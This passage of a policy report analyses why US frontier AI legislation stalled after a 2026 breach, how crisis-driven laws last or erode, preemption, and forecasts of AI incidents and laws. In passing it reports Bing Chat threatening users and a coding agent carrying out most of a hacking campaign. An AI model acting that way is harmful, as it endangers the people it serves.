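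These surveys used different questions, so they can't show whether the breach changed opinion. Testing that would require asking the same question before and after July 16, as pollsters did about building nuclear plants before and after Three Mile Island. But the surveys suggest that Congress failed to act in September for reasons other than a lack of public concern.

### The November elections

Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Lau and colleagues write that voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate to address AI policy. They cite an NBC exit poll in which a majority of voters said that AI and data centers had strongly influenced whom they voted for.

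The poll is weak evidence of a mandate for safety legislation. As reported, the result combines AI with data centers, and voters may worry about data centers because of electricity prices, noise or land use. It also doesn't show what those voters wanted. Someone who liked the jobs a data center brought could have given the same answer as someone who feared losing control of AI. The president's party usually loses House seats in midterm elections, so the election result alone can't show that AI decided it.

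Preparations for the new Congress began within weeks. On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as the federal standard. The revised act would also expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. More than two dozen House members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, whose founders plan to help write bills.

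In December, lawmakers had still not agreed on whether federal rules should preempt state ones or whether the Senate needed a new committee for AI, according to AP. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats look for common ground with the White House's March 2026 legislative framework. By AP's summary, the framework aims to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and educate Americans about AI. None of these goals concerns the catastrophic risks that the frontier bills address, so Congress could pass a deal on the framework without any frontier rules.

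The elections may matter sooner in the states. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. All three states with frontier safety laws had one party in full control when they passed them. Massachusetts was already considering a frontier bill with independent audits. But full control doesn't guarantee a law, and many of the winning candidates had campaigned on data centers and digital surveillance rather than frontier safety.

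### Which condition was missing in September?

In Kingdon's terms, the problem stream was ready by September. Senators from both parties were negotiating, and a leading developer was asking for regulation. The policy and politics streams were weaker.

The policy stream contained many proposals but no strong bill. The test of Kingdon's theory suggested earlier defines a strong bill as one with a complete text, an active sponsor and the committee chair's support. The FRONTIER Act had a complete text and two active sponsors, but Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said only, "I'm not sure if we'll get there before the election." The Senate draft had the support of the committee chair and the majority leader but no finished text. A bill with all three might have reached the floor.

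Trump was the main obstacle in the political stream. Reuters judged that even a bill that passed Congress was unlikely to become law, since he had suggested he would not sign one. His opposition may also have discouraged Republican senators from compromising.

The order of events suggests that disagreement over the text was separate from Trump's opposition. Senators had failed to agree in July, and Gold reported their renewed disagreement on September 11, three days before Trump's post about guardrails. But Trump had already shown that he preferred voluntary measures. His June 2 executive order set up a voluntary process for vetting advanced models, which could have influenced Republican negotiators.

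The calendar made both problems worse. The breach became public in the nineteenth month of a two-year Congress, three months later in the cycle than the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Congress had 171 days left, with an election during that time. But President Joe Biden signed a gun law 32 days after the Uvalde shooting, so a bill with broad support could have passed in the time available.

Fading attention is a poor explanation for the stall. Downs would expect interest to fall as people realized what a solution would cost, but political interest seems to have been higher in mid-September than in July because new incidents and warnings kept arriving. Weekly counts of news stories and committee hearings would test this properly. In Herweg, Huss and Zohlnhöfer's terms, an agenda window was open in September, but a decision window for a particular bill never opened.

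### Did the election close the window or open another?

The election gave House members a reason to leave Washington in mid-September, which ended the chance of passing a law before Election Day. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI bill on the House floor in December. Eleven bills containing most of the rest of his June draft had cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by September 17. In December, Congress focused on Nvidia and the chip bills.

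The election also removed some veto points. From January, Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills reach the floor in both chambers. But the filibuster and the presidential veto remain. Even if every Democrat votes for a bill, it will need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoes it, an override would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. Adding a provision to a must-pass bill might avoid a veto, because Trump would have to reject the whole bill to stop that provision.

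A second policy window opens in January only if a bill's chances improve markedly then. They might, because a majority willing to hold hearings and votes removes the obstacle that stopped the FRONTIER Act. Nat Purser, whose organization advocates audits of frontier developers, told AP that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress." But a bill would still need Republican votes and Trump's signature, and Democrats may now write bolder bills that fewer Republicans can support. Trahan's revision could be an early sign of this.

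A second window would be the predictable kind, which Howlett found most common, since everyone knew the date of the election. It would also make the breach's influence harder to trace, because if Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, the election might explain it equally well. A researcher would want to check whether the winning candidates had promised such a law before July 16.

### Rival explanations

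Several other events could explain the interest in AI legislation. Coxon's resignation came weeks after the July bills, so it cannot have caused them. Its effect on the September surge is harder to isolate, because he resigned, OpenAI published its post and industry leaders called for slower development within about a week. The House members' letter, as FedScoop describes it, relied mainly on the companies' incident disclosures. Those disclosures began with the breach, although Anthropic's and Meta's incidents might have become public without it.

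The companies' lobbying could have worked in either direction. Leading AI firms had launched political groups before the midterms to oppose state AI regulation and support sympathetic candidates. The largest, Leading the Future, had raised more than $100 million by late 2025, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025). A photograph in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, meeting Cruz on the day the senator postponed the markup. The meeting is not evidence that Altman asked for the delay, and Cruz gave a different reason for it.

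OpenAI's public position in September also makes it hard to blame the whole industry for the stall. Lehane asked for mandatory federal rules while Johnson was saying that companies could regulate themselves. But a company can endorse legislation in public and weaken it in private, and OpenAI wanted the rules to cover only a handful of large laboratories. Lobbying is therefore more likely to explain what a bill contains than why Congress took up the subject. Dated drafts of the Senate bill, with the names of those who asked for each change, would help settle the question.

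Disputes over data centers may explain much of the election result but little of the legislation from July. The frontier-model bills concerned audits, shutdowns and catastrophic risk rather than electricity prices or land use. If the new Congress mainly passes laws on data centers and does not regulate frontier models, that would suggest voters' local complaints mattered more than the breach.

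## What happens to laws after enactment: durability, erosion and lock-in

If Congress passes a frontier AI law in 2027, that law could lose its force within a few years if a later Congress repeals it or an agency stops enforcing it. A weak law could also survive for decades because nobody could gather the votes to improve it. Researchers have tracked American laws and programs to learn which ones last, but they have seldom separated those that followed a shock from the rest.

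### Which laws and programs last

Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, examined why Congress leaves some significant laws alone for years and amends others soon after passing them. They found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable than laws written by strong, unified ones, which can write the law they want and protect it from later changes. Coalitions tend to be diverse when different parties control Congress and the presidency, or when the House and Senate differ widely in ideology. Court rulings, later political conditions and features of the law itself also affected how durable laws were.

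This finding conflicts with the common advice that bipartisan laws are safer. A compromise often contains provisions that each side would like to remove once it has the votes. But amendments can strengthen a law as well as weaken it, so a law that Congress often amends isn't necessarily eroding. A frontier law passed in 2027 would probably need the support of a Democratic Congress and a Republican president, and Congress tends to reopen laws made by that kind of coalition.

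*After Enactment* (Berry, Burden and Howell, 2010) followed every domestic program the federal government established between 1971 and 2003. Congress commonly restructured or ended these programs, and was more likely to do so when its partisan makeup had changed substantially since a program's creation. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik cited the study's estimate that a program has a 4 to 5 percent chance of changing form or ending in each of its first ten years. At that rate, 60 to 66 percent of programs would survive their first decade intact.

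Programs are most vulnerable in that first decade. The average risk may fall afterward because programs become safer as they gain staff and supporters, an effect known as increasing returns, but it can also fall because fragile programs tend to end first. Suppose 50 fragile programs each have a 10 percent chance of ending every year, and 50 sturdy ones each have a 1 percent chance. The average risk starts at 5.5 percent. After twenty years most of the fragile programs have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is about 2.2 percent, although no program has become safer. The study covered programs that mainly distribute money or services, whereas laws that impose duties on companies have fewer obvious beneficiaries and may be easier to weaken.

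### Why airline deregulation lasted and tax reform did not

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Patashnik examined what happened to major American reforms after they became law. He argued that a reform lasts if it changes the politics around it. The reform has to break up the institutions through which opponents could undo it, and companies or other groups have to make investments that depend on it.

Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which routes US airlines could fly and what fares they could charge. Congress phased out these powers and closed the board at the end of 1984, so an airline that wanted protection from competitors no longer had an agency to ask. After deregulation, airlines reorganized their routes around hub airports, and new carriers entered the market. Several airlines later went bankrupt and passengers complained about the service, but Congress never brought back the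 old controls.

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, including a cut in the top income tax rate from 50 to 28 percent. But the congressional committees that had granted the old tax breaks kept the power to grant new ones, and few taxpayers had a reason to defend the reform as a whole. Congress raised the top rate to 31 percent in 1990 and 39.6 percent in 1993, and it kept adding tax breaks.

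Broad support at passage does not guarantee that a law will last, either. In 1988 large majorities in both chambers expanded Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, to cover catastrophic illness. Better-off retirees had to pay an extra tax, and many of them saw the cost before any benefit. Congress repealed most of the expansion the following year.

Patashnik knew how each reform had turned out before he explained it, so his theory needs testing on laws whose outcomes are not yet known. A law that requires outside audits creates a market for auditors, who then have a reason to defend it. The theory therefore predicts fairly clearly that Illinois's AI audit requirement, which begins in 2028, will become harder to repeal once auditors have clients. California's SB 53 requires no audits, so it creates no comparable group.

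### The case against legislating in a crisis

Ohlrogge (2022) notes in *Financial Crises and Legislation* that many scholars of financial regulation attribute most American financial legislation to crises. Some consider this the reason the laws are bad, while others think constructive reform can't pass without a crisis.

The law professor Roberta Romano is a leading critic of crisis legislation. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, explains how she thinks it goes wrong:

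1. During a crisis, the media and the public demand action. A legislator who wants to be re-elected finds it easier to explain a new law than a decision to wait.
2. Nobody yet knows what caused the crisis. Financial firms also change faster than regulators can learn about them, so new rules tend to address the last problem.
3. Congress needs a text quickly and takes proposals that advocates already had, often for unrelated problems.
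4. Congress is slow to correct the law even after people widely recognize its faults.

Romano sees the ready proposal, which Kingdon considered a condition for success, as a source of error. Advocates had promoted the main governance rules in Sarbanes-Oxley for some time, but she finds that research gave the rules minimal support, both before and after Congress passed them. As evidence that mistakes persist, she points out that Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one of the act's audit requirements. That exemption was part of Dodd-Frank, which was also a crisis law.

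Romano thinks leaving the details to agencies doesn't solve the problem. Dodd-Frank called for 400 rules and 87 studies, and by its first anniversary the agencies had missed 104 deadlines for rules. She suspects that legislators delegate partly so they can take credit for acting and blame an agency if the policy fails.

Her remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. According to The Regulatory Review, Congress would put criteria for judging the law into the original text and apply them five or six years later. Regulators could also grant exemptions and test rules on a small scale. Blackman's *Regulating After Crises* (2011) quotes a similar proposal from Larry Ribstein and Henry Butler, who wrote a book about Sarbanes-Oxley.

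Some of this evidence is weak. Romano notes that Dodd-Frank is 848 pages long and the Glass-Steagall banking act of 1933 only 37, but a more complicated financial system may need longer laws. Congress can also be as slow to repair a law that does too little as one that does too much.

*Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (Romano, 2024) later compared financial laws that followed crises with laws that didn't. In a presentation of the study, Romano (2024) reported that crises were associated with legislation and that crisis laws differed significantly from others in regulatory impact. Her paper *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* attributes part of the difference to heavier media attention, more liberal Congresses and the way Congress deliberates after a crisis.

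Her comparison measures how much regulation the laws produced, not how long they lasted. No well-known study makes the same comparison for durability. A researcher could start with a list of significant laws, use a rule fixed in advance to mark those that followed a shock, and check how soon Congress weakened each one. People would disagree about which laws to mark. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a reply to Romano's theory, argues that many kinds of events lead to financial laws and that the coalitions behind them rarely last.

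### The case for legislating before attention fades

John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, agrees that financial reform follows crises but draws the opposite conclusion. *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2012) summarizes his argument. Investors are numerous and poorly organized, so smaller groups with more money usually shape the law. A major crisis interrupts this pattern because it encourages political entrepreneurs to bear the cost of organizing investors. Once the public loses interest, the better-organized groups regain their influence and weaken the reform.

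By this reasoning, a legislature that waits until it understands the crisis will be too late to pass a reform. A sunset clause would make matters worse, because supporters would have to win a second vote when few people were paying attention. Romano expects excessive rules to survive because Congress is slow to remove them, while Coffee expects useful rules to disappear because the companies that dislike them keep lobbying against them.

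Dodd-Frank's history gives each of them some support. In December 2014 Congress removed one of the act's limits on banks' derivatives trading by attaching the repeal to a must-pass spending bill. Broader amendments became law in May 2018, after the Senate passed them 67 to 31 with 17 votes from the Democratic side. They raised the asset threshold at which a bank automatically faced the stricter federal rules from $50 billion to $250 billion and reduced stress testing, which estimates whether a bank could survive a severe recession. Coffee (2018) thought stress testing might have been the most useful part of Dodd-Frank and called its rollback predictable.

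Midsized banks were well organized and had a specific complaint, so their success fits his theory. But most of the act survived. Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency in 2018, yet they left in place the consumer protection agency, the main rules on derivatives and the procedure for closing large financial firms that are failing. The House had voted in 2017 to repeal much more, but the Senate never took up its bill. The main amendments also came nearly eight years after enactment, which is about as slow as Romano would expect.

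It is hard to say whether the 2018 amendments eroded the Dodd-Frank Act or corrected it. Barney Frank, one of the act's two namesakes, agreed that the $50 billion threshold was too low. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed in March 2023. In its review, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers, its supervisors and the looser rules that followed the 2018 law. But rising interest rates ruined the bank, and the Federal Reserve's stress tests at the time modeled falling rates, so testing the bank under the old rules might not have revealed the danger.

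The PATRIOT Act shows how sunset clauses work in practice. Congress gave 16 of its surveillance provisions an expiry date:

| Deadline | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2005 | Passed two short extensions, then made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent in March 2006 |
| December 31, 2009 | Extended the other two several times, eventually to June 1, 2015 |
| June 1, 2015 | Let them lapse briefly, then renewed them but ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records |
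| December 15, 2019 | Extended them to March 15, 2020, then let them lapse |

The deadlines forced Congress to debate the law again, as Romano would want, but at the first review it made most of the emergency powers permanent. Congress imposed a serious limit only in 2015, after Snowden revealed the phone records program and a federal appeals court ruled that the law did not authorize it. By then critics had new information, and supporters of the powers had to pass a bill to keep them.

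The PATRIOT Act is an imperfect comparison for AI safety law because intelligence agencies wanted to keep its powers and were well placed to argue for them. A sunset clause on AI safety duties would instead favor the law's opponents, since the companies that bear the cost would only have to block a renewal. Whether a sunset clause protects the public or deprives it of a useful law therefore depends on who is organized.

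### Early AI laws that governments delayed or replaced

In May 2024, Colorado passed a broad AI law requiring companies that built or used AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026, but in August 2025 the legislature postponed them to June 30, 2026. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) reports that Colorado replaced the act in May 2026, so companies never had to comply with the original law. The National Law Review gives January 1, 2027, as the start date for the state's rules on automated decisions.

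The European Union postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also postponed duties for AI in products such as medical devices by a year, to August 2028. The change took effect six days before the original 2026 deadline. The delay had a practical reason as well as a political one, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late.

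The EU and Colorado cases show that a government can undo or postpone an early AI law, though a postponed law remains enacted. The EU kept its rules for general-purpose models, and Colorado replaced its law rather than leaving the subject unregulated. Neither case involved frontier safety laws, which put duties on a few large developers. Colorado's original act covered far more businesses, so it had more potential opponents.

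Both laws may have been easier to change because their duties began long after enactment. During the delay, companies could foresee the costs, but nobody had yet benefited from the protection, and few firms had made the investments that Patashnik thinks protect a reform. Illinois's audit requirement now has a similar delay.

Federal rules on the government's own use of AI suggest that some duties last better than others. Gaikwad and colleagues trace these rules from December 2020, when agencies first had to list the AI systems they used. A 2024 memorandum added requirements for human review, appeals, notice to people affected by AI and a way for them to opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 kept the lists, human oversight and appeals but dropped the notice and opt-out requirements. The lists survived two changes of president, possibly because they cost little and are useful to the government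 itself. Even requirements that stay in force may not be carried out. The same paper cites a review that could verify that agencies had implemented fewer than 40 percent of 45 federal AI requirements.

### Preemption

Federal preemption could do more than any state law to lock in the shape of AI regulation, because it can block AI laws in all fifty states at once. In May 2025 the House voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state AI regulation. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it, and many Republican senators had been willing to accept some version of it until a last-minute compromise collapsed.

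President Trump then sought some of the same effect without Congress. His December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous AI laws," according to CSIS. The order couldn't cancel a state law by itself. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt existing and future state AI laws.

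Both proposals differ from the FRONTIER Act, whose preemption of state laws would last three years. If Congress then did nothing, states would regain their powers automatically, whereas permanent preemption would remain until its opponents won votes in both chambers and the president's signature. After the November elections, The National Law Review judged congressional preemption "far less likely," because Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed.

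A weak federal law on spam email blocked a stronger state law. In September 2003 California banned most commercial email that people hadn't agreed to receive. Three months later Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, which lets companies send such messages until the recipient objects. The act overrode most of California's law before it took effect, and more than twenty years later Congress has still not required consent.

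### Copied definitions and industry practice

State laws may also become entrenched because legislators copy one another. CSIS compared nine frontier AI frameworks, including state bills, EU guidance and company commitments, and found four duties in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing the risks of models and taking steps to reduce those risks. The American bills also define catastrophic risk similarly, usually with a threshold of more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU covers smaller models and a wider range of harms, including violations of people's rights.

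Each time a state copies a law, copying it becomes more attractive to other states, since sponsors save the work of drafting and companies prefer rules they already follow. So far this has not stopped New York and Illinois from going further than California. Definitions may be harder to change than duties. A company can meet the shortest reporting deadline everywhere, but if two states define a frontier model differently, it may not know which of its products each law covers. The usual definition of catastrophe excludes incidents that harm a business without killing anyone, unless the damage is enormous, although such incidents may be evidence of a catastrophic risk.

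Industry practice can limit the law in another way. California, for example, lets developers decide much of what their safety frameworks contain. If developers wrote weaker frameworks, the law would protect people less, even though no legislature had voted to change it. Ideas that companies defeat can also return. SB 1047's shutdown requirement is missing from the later state laws, but a similar idea appeared in Congress in the AI Kill Switch Act.

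The California frontier report based its warning about lock-in on the early internet, whose security flaws persisted as commercial use grew. That lesson fits technical standards better than statutes, because a legislature can change a definition in one vote but can't rebuild thousands of connected systems that way. For instance, networks originally accepted one another's announcements about where to send traffic without checking them, and a network that starts checking gains little until other networks publish records to check against. If the comparison holds, early AI rules matter most where they affect how companies design their systems, such as whether AI agents keep records that investigators can read after an incident.

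### Should lawmakers wait for evidence?

The internet's history favors acting early, but that means acting on less evidence. The International AI Safety Report, which Gaikwad and colleagues cite, calls this the "evidence dilemma," and it closely resembles the Collingridge dilemma.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that waiting for evidence can keep it from ever appearing, because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. Past experience can also mislead when a failure has no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986.

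Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They list 15 regulatory goals that would help governments identify and study risks, and argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to pass such rules rather than delay them.

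The people they criticize worry about commitments that later prove mistaken. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from highly capable AI, because there are no past data to calibrate a prediction. They think policymakers should not act on such estimates. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote in 2024 that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers adopt "highly committal policy."

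These positions leave room for agreement on disclosure. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and evaluations, though Casper and colleagues complain that the group gave regulators no particular role in either. Bommasani later helped lead the California report that shaped SB 53, which is mostly process regulation. The sharper disagreement is over limits on what developers may build or release, such as SB 1047's shutdown requirement.

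Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more AI evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. The comparison shows that companies can misuse such calls, but not how often waiting is a mistake, because the feared harms of tobacco and fossil fuels proved real. A fair test would also include technologies whose feared harms never arrived. Process rules can also become entrenched, even if they require the wrong information.

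### When a weak first law helps a stronger one

Advocates who can't pass a strong law have to decide whether to accept a weak one. Four American laws show how differently that can turn out:

| First law | What it left out | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906 | Any check on a drug's safety before sale | The agency that enforced it sought a new law in 1933, and Congress passed one in 1938 |
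| Toxic Substances Control Act, 1976 | Safety testing for most chemicals already on sale | Congress did not substantially strengthen it until 2016 |
| CAN-SPAM Act, 2003 | A requirement to get consent before sending commercial email | It overrode a stricter California law |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Independent audits | Illinois reused much of its text and added audits in 2026 |

The 1906 law helped because it gave officials a reason to look for its faults. They collected examples of dangerous products they had no power to remove and used them to argue for a replacement. The 1976 chemicals law also made an agency responsible for the problem, but the legal burdens on the agency were so heavy that it rarely restricted a chemical already on the market. Because Congress had left states room to regulate chemicals, several had passed their own rules by the 2010s, and manufacturers who disliked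 the differences between them became more willing to accept a stronger federal law.

A weak law can also close a policy window by making the problem seem solved. SB 53 didn't have this effect in New York or Illinois, where legislators were already working on their own bills. It might have if Congress had passed it as a national law.

Four laws chosen as illustrations can't show how often each outcome occurs, but they suggest what to look for in a federal AI bill. The FRONTIER Act's audits and incident reports would give advocates evidence for a stronger law, and its preemption would expire after three years. If Congress required the same audits and reports with permanent preemption, the evidence would still accumulate, but only Congress could act on it, and 41 senators could block any improvement.

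## Forecasts: whether a window for AI legislation can be anticipated

Advocates and lawmakers who want to be ready for the next policy window have to guess when it will open. A forecaster could try to predict whether a serious AI incident will happen, whether it will hold the attention of the public and officials, and whether a legislature will pass a law in response. An incident can be likely even when a law is unlikely, but people often treat a forecast of an incident as a forecast of a law.

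### From an incident to a law

Suppose serious AI incidents happen once every two years on average, half of them draw sustained attention, and two in five of those lead to a law. One incident in five would then lead to a law. These figures are illustrative, not estimates.

If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of at least one within *t* years is:

P(incident) = 1 − e^(−λt)

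Here λ is the average number of incidents a year and e is about 2.718. Over two years λt equals 1, so the chance of an incident is 63 percent. If a share *p* of incidents lead to a law, the chance of at least one such law is:

P(law) = 1 − e^(−λpt)

With *p* at 0.2, the exponent is −0.2 and the chance is 18 percent. Multiplying 63 percent by one-fifth gives only 13 percent, which is too low because two years may bring more than one incident. If a law takes six months to pass, only incidents in the first 18 months can lead to a law within the two years, and the chance falls from 18 to 14 percent.

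An accurate forecast of AI incidents can still mislead people about the chance of a law. If incidents become twice as common but only one in twenty leads to a law, the chance of an incident within two years rises to 86 percent, while the chance of a law in that period falls to about 10 percent.

The value of *p* is hard to estimate because it depends on disputes that have little to do with the incident. Eighteen days after the Hugging Face breach became public, a commentary in Fortune (2026) complained that Washington was using its political capital on the question of whether federal law should override state law. More than 250 state lawmakers had recently opposed such preemption. Nobody could have inferred that obstacle from a forecast of AI hacking.

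Incidents are also unlikely to be independent of one another. A new generation of models can give several companies the same dangerous capability at once, and one company's disclosure may lead others to search their own records. Two other companies disclosed incidents within two months of the Hugging Face breach.

If incidents always came in threes, with one cluster every six years on average, the rate would still be 0.5 incidents a year, but the chance of at least one within two years would drop from 63 to 28 percent. If Congress reacted to a cluster as it would to a single incident, the chance of a law would drop from 18 to 6 percent. Each cluster would need a 60 percent chance of producing a law to bring that back to 18 percent. Clusters may well influence Congress more than single incidents do, since further tanker accidents followed the Exxon Valdez spill before Congress acted, but nobody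 has measured how much more.

Legislative responses can be linked too, because the same committee chairs and president respond to incidents in the same two years. If half of all Congresses had a two-in-five chance of passing a law after each incident, and the other half had no chance, the average would again be one in five. But five incidents during one Congress would lead to no law 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if each incident had an independent one-in-five chance. After one incident fails to produce a law, a forecaster should therefore lower the estimated chance of a law after the next one under the same leaders.

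### Forecasts of incidents

Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI will cause serious harm, partly because they use different thresholds. On the public forecasting platform Metaculus, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* asks about an event that causes at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The community's estimate was 75 percent in January 2025 and 80 percent that October. For a similar question with thresholds of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, the estimate was 25 percent in December 2024, from only 36 forecasters, and 40 percent ten months later.

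The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that ended on June 10, about a month before the breach. Respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62 percent among experts, 70 percent among superforecasters (people with unusually accurate forecasting records), and 35 percent among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two figures gives roughly a 16 percent chance by 2031, although medians don't combine exactly.

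That is far below Metaculus's 80 percent for almost the same period. An event that killed 100 people would usually meet both definitions, so most of the gap must come either from real disagreement or from events that cost between $1 billion and $100 billion and kill few people. If the second explanation is right, Metaculus users mainly consider an expensive incident likely, not a deadly one. An expensive failure without deaths might resemble the WorldCom fraud, which led to a law in 35 days, or WannaCry, after which very little changed internationally.

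Counts of all reported incidents are even less useful for predicting laws. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog, listed 233 incidents for 2024. If one in five had led to a law, there would have been about 47 laws. A growing count may also reflect better reporting rather than more harm.

Few forecasts of serious incidents have reached their deadlines. In *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), Metaculus asked forecasters whether a major attack before 2025 would use language models in an important way. The final estimate was 0.4 percent, and the question resolved "no." Less than a year after the deadline, Anthropic reported a hacking campaign in which its coding agent had done most of the work. When the technology changes this fast, a correct forecast for one year can be a poor guide to the next.

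### Forecasts of laws

More forecasts of federal AI laws have resolved, nearly all of them "no." The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes* asked whether Congress would pass an AI law with binding requirements before 2026. The final crowd forecast was 1 percent, and no such law passed. The Take It Down Act became law in 2025, but according to the question's background, it deals with publishing AI-generated content rather than with AI systems themselves.

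A final forecast of 1 percent is little evidence of skill, because by then forecasters could see how few days Congress had left. Good and bad forecasters are also hard to tell apart when the event is rare. Suppose Congress passes an AI law in one year out of ten. The Brier score, a common measure of error, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting a law as 1 and no law as 0. Someone who forecasts 10 percent every year would average 0.090. Someone who forecasts 1 percent would average 0.098, which is only slightly worse even though that forecast is a tenth of the true probability.

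Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, bet that Congress would pass major AI legislation before 2025. He stood to win $400 or lose $800, so the bet made sense only if he thought the chance was above two-thirds. A law in any of several fields would have counted, from data privacy to the training of large models, but Congress passed no major AI law in that time. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study of expert opinion, has been more accurate so far. It found comprehensive federal action unlikely in the near term and suggested that progress might depend on states and voluntary measures.

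Several platforms took forecasts for 2026:

- Orrery, a site that tracks prediction markets, showed a Polymarket contract on a federal AI safety law at 26 to 28 percent in May. It recorded six jumps of between 3 and 9.5 points in a single day, yet the price never ended a jump above 28 percent, so it must have kept falling back.
- ClearMarket's *Will AI regulation become law by the end of 2026?* showed a Kalshi contract at 17 percent on June 3. Traders had exchanged only $31 in the previous 24 hours.
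- Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* stood at 21 percent on July 26, ten days after the breach became public, with 820 forecasters.
- *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?*, a play-money market, stood at 38 percent in November 2025. It would count even a narrow law that penalized states for regulating AI.

These figures can't show whether the breach raised expectations, because the questions differ. Under the Metaculus question's criteria, for example, an executive order counts if it imposes at least one new safety requirement on a private developer or deployer. A president can sign such an order in a day, and the question runs until the end of the year.

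Details of wording can decide whether a forecast was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The June 12 export-control order on two Anthropic models came two days after the survey closed, but it didn't count because the company had already released the models.

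Only one of these exercises included a direct question about how much an incident would matter. In the spring of 2023, Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, brought together about 20 forecasters and specialists. Five or six of them answered a typical question. Respondents gave a 10 percent chance that by 2025 the United States would restrict the computing power used to train AI, and a 30 percent chance if a "moderate AI catastrophe" came first.

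The threefold difference is weaker evidence than it looks. The workshop defined a moderate catastrophe as a disaster that prompted a public statement of concern from a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council. An incident that meets this definition has already drawn an official response, so it is more likely than other incidents to lead to a policy. The participants were also guessing, and the United States did not adopt such a limit.

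The forecasters underestimated a milder policy, giving a 15 percent chance that the government would require reports on large training runs by 2026. President Biden imposed such a requirement by executive order about six months later, without a disaster, which shows that a president can act even when forecasters expect nothing from Congress.

### A test on past decisions

Another way to measure foresight is to hide the outcomes of past decisions and ask a forecaster to predict them. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) tests language models this way. Its dataset contains 1,233 AI laws, bills and other policies from around the world, with words such as "enacted" and "vetoed" removed from the summaries. The models had to predict whether each measure in the test set would be adopted, whom it would affect and whether it would help or harm them.

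Adoption forecasts were scored by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of adopted measures that a forecaster gets right and the share of failed ones. Ordinary accuracy would favor pessimistic forecasters because few bills pass. Of 558 AI-related bills in Congress since 2015, only 14 became law, so someone who always predicted failure would be right 97 percent of the time. Their balanced accuracy would be 50 percent, no better than tossing a coin.

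| What the forecast used | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| The bill alone | 0.80 |
| Only the jurisdiction | 0.86 |
| The bill and dated events that came before it | 0.89 |

Adding earlier events raised the score by nine points, which fits the idea that timing and political pressure affect a bill's chances. But a rule based only on where a measure came from did better than a model that used the bill's text. Most of the apparent skill could therefore come from predicting failure, since bills in Congress usually fail. A version in which AI agents played the affected parties scored 0.96, but Le and colleagues treat this only as an upper bound because information about the outcomes had contaminated it.

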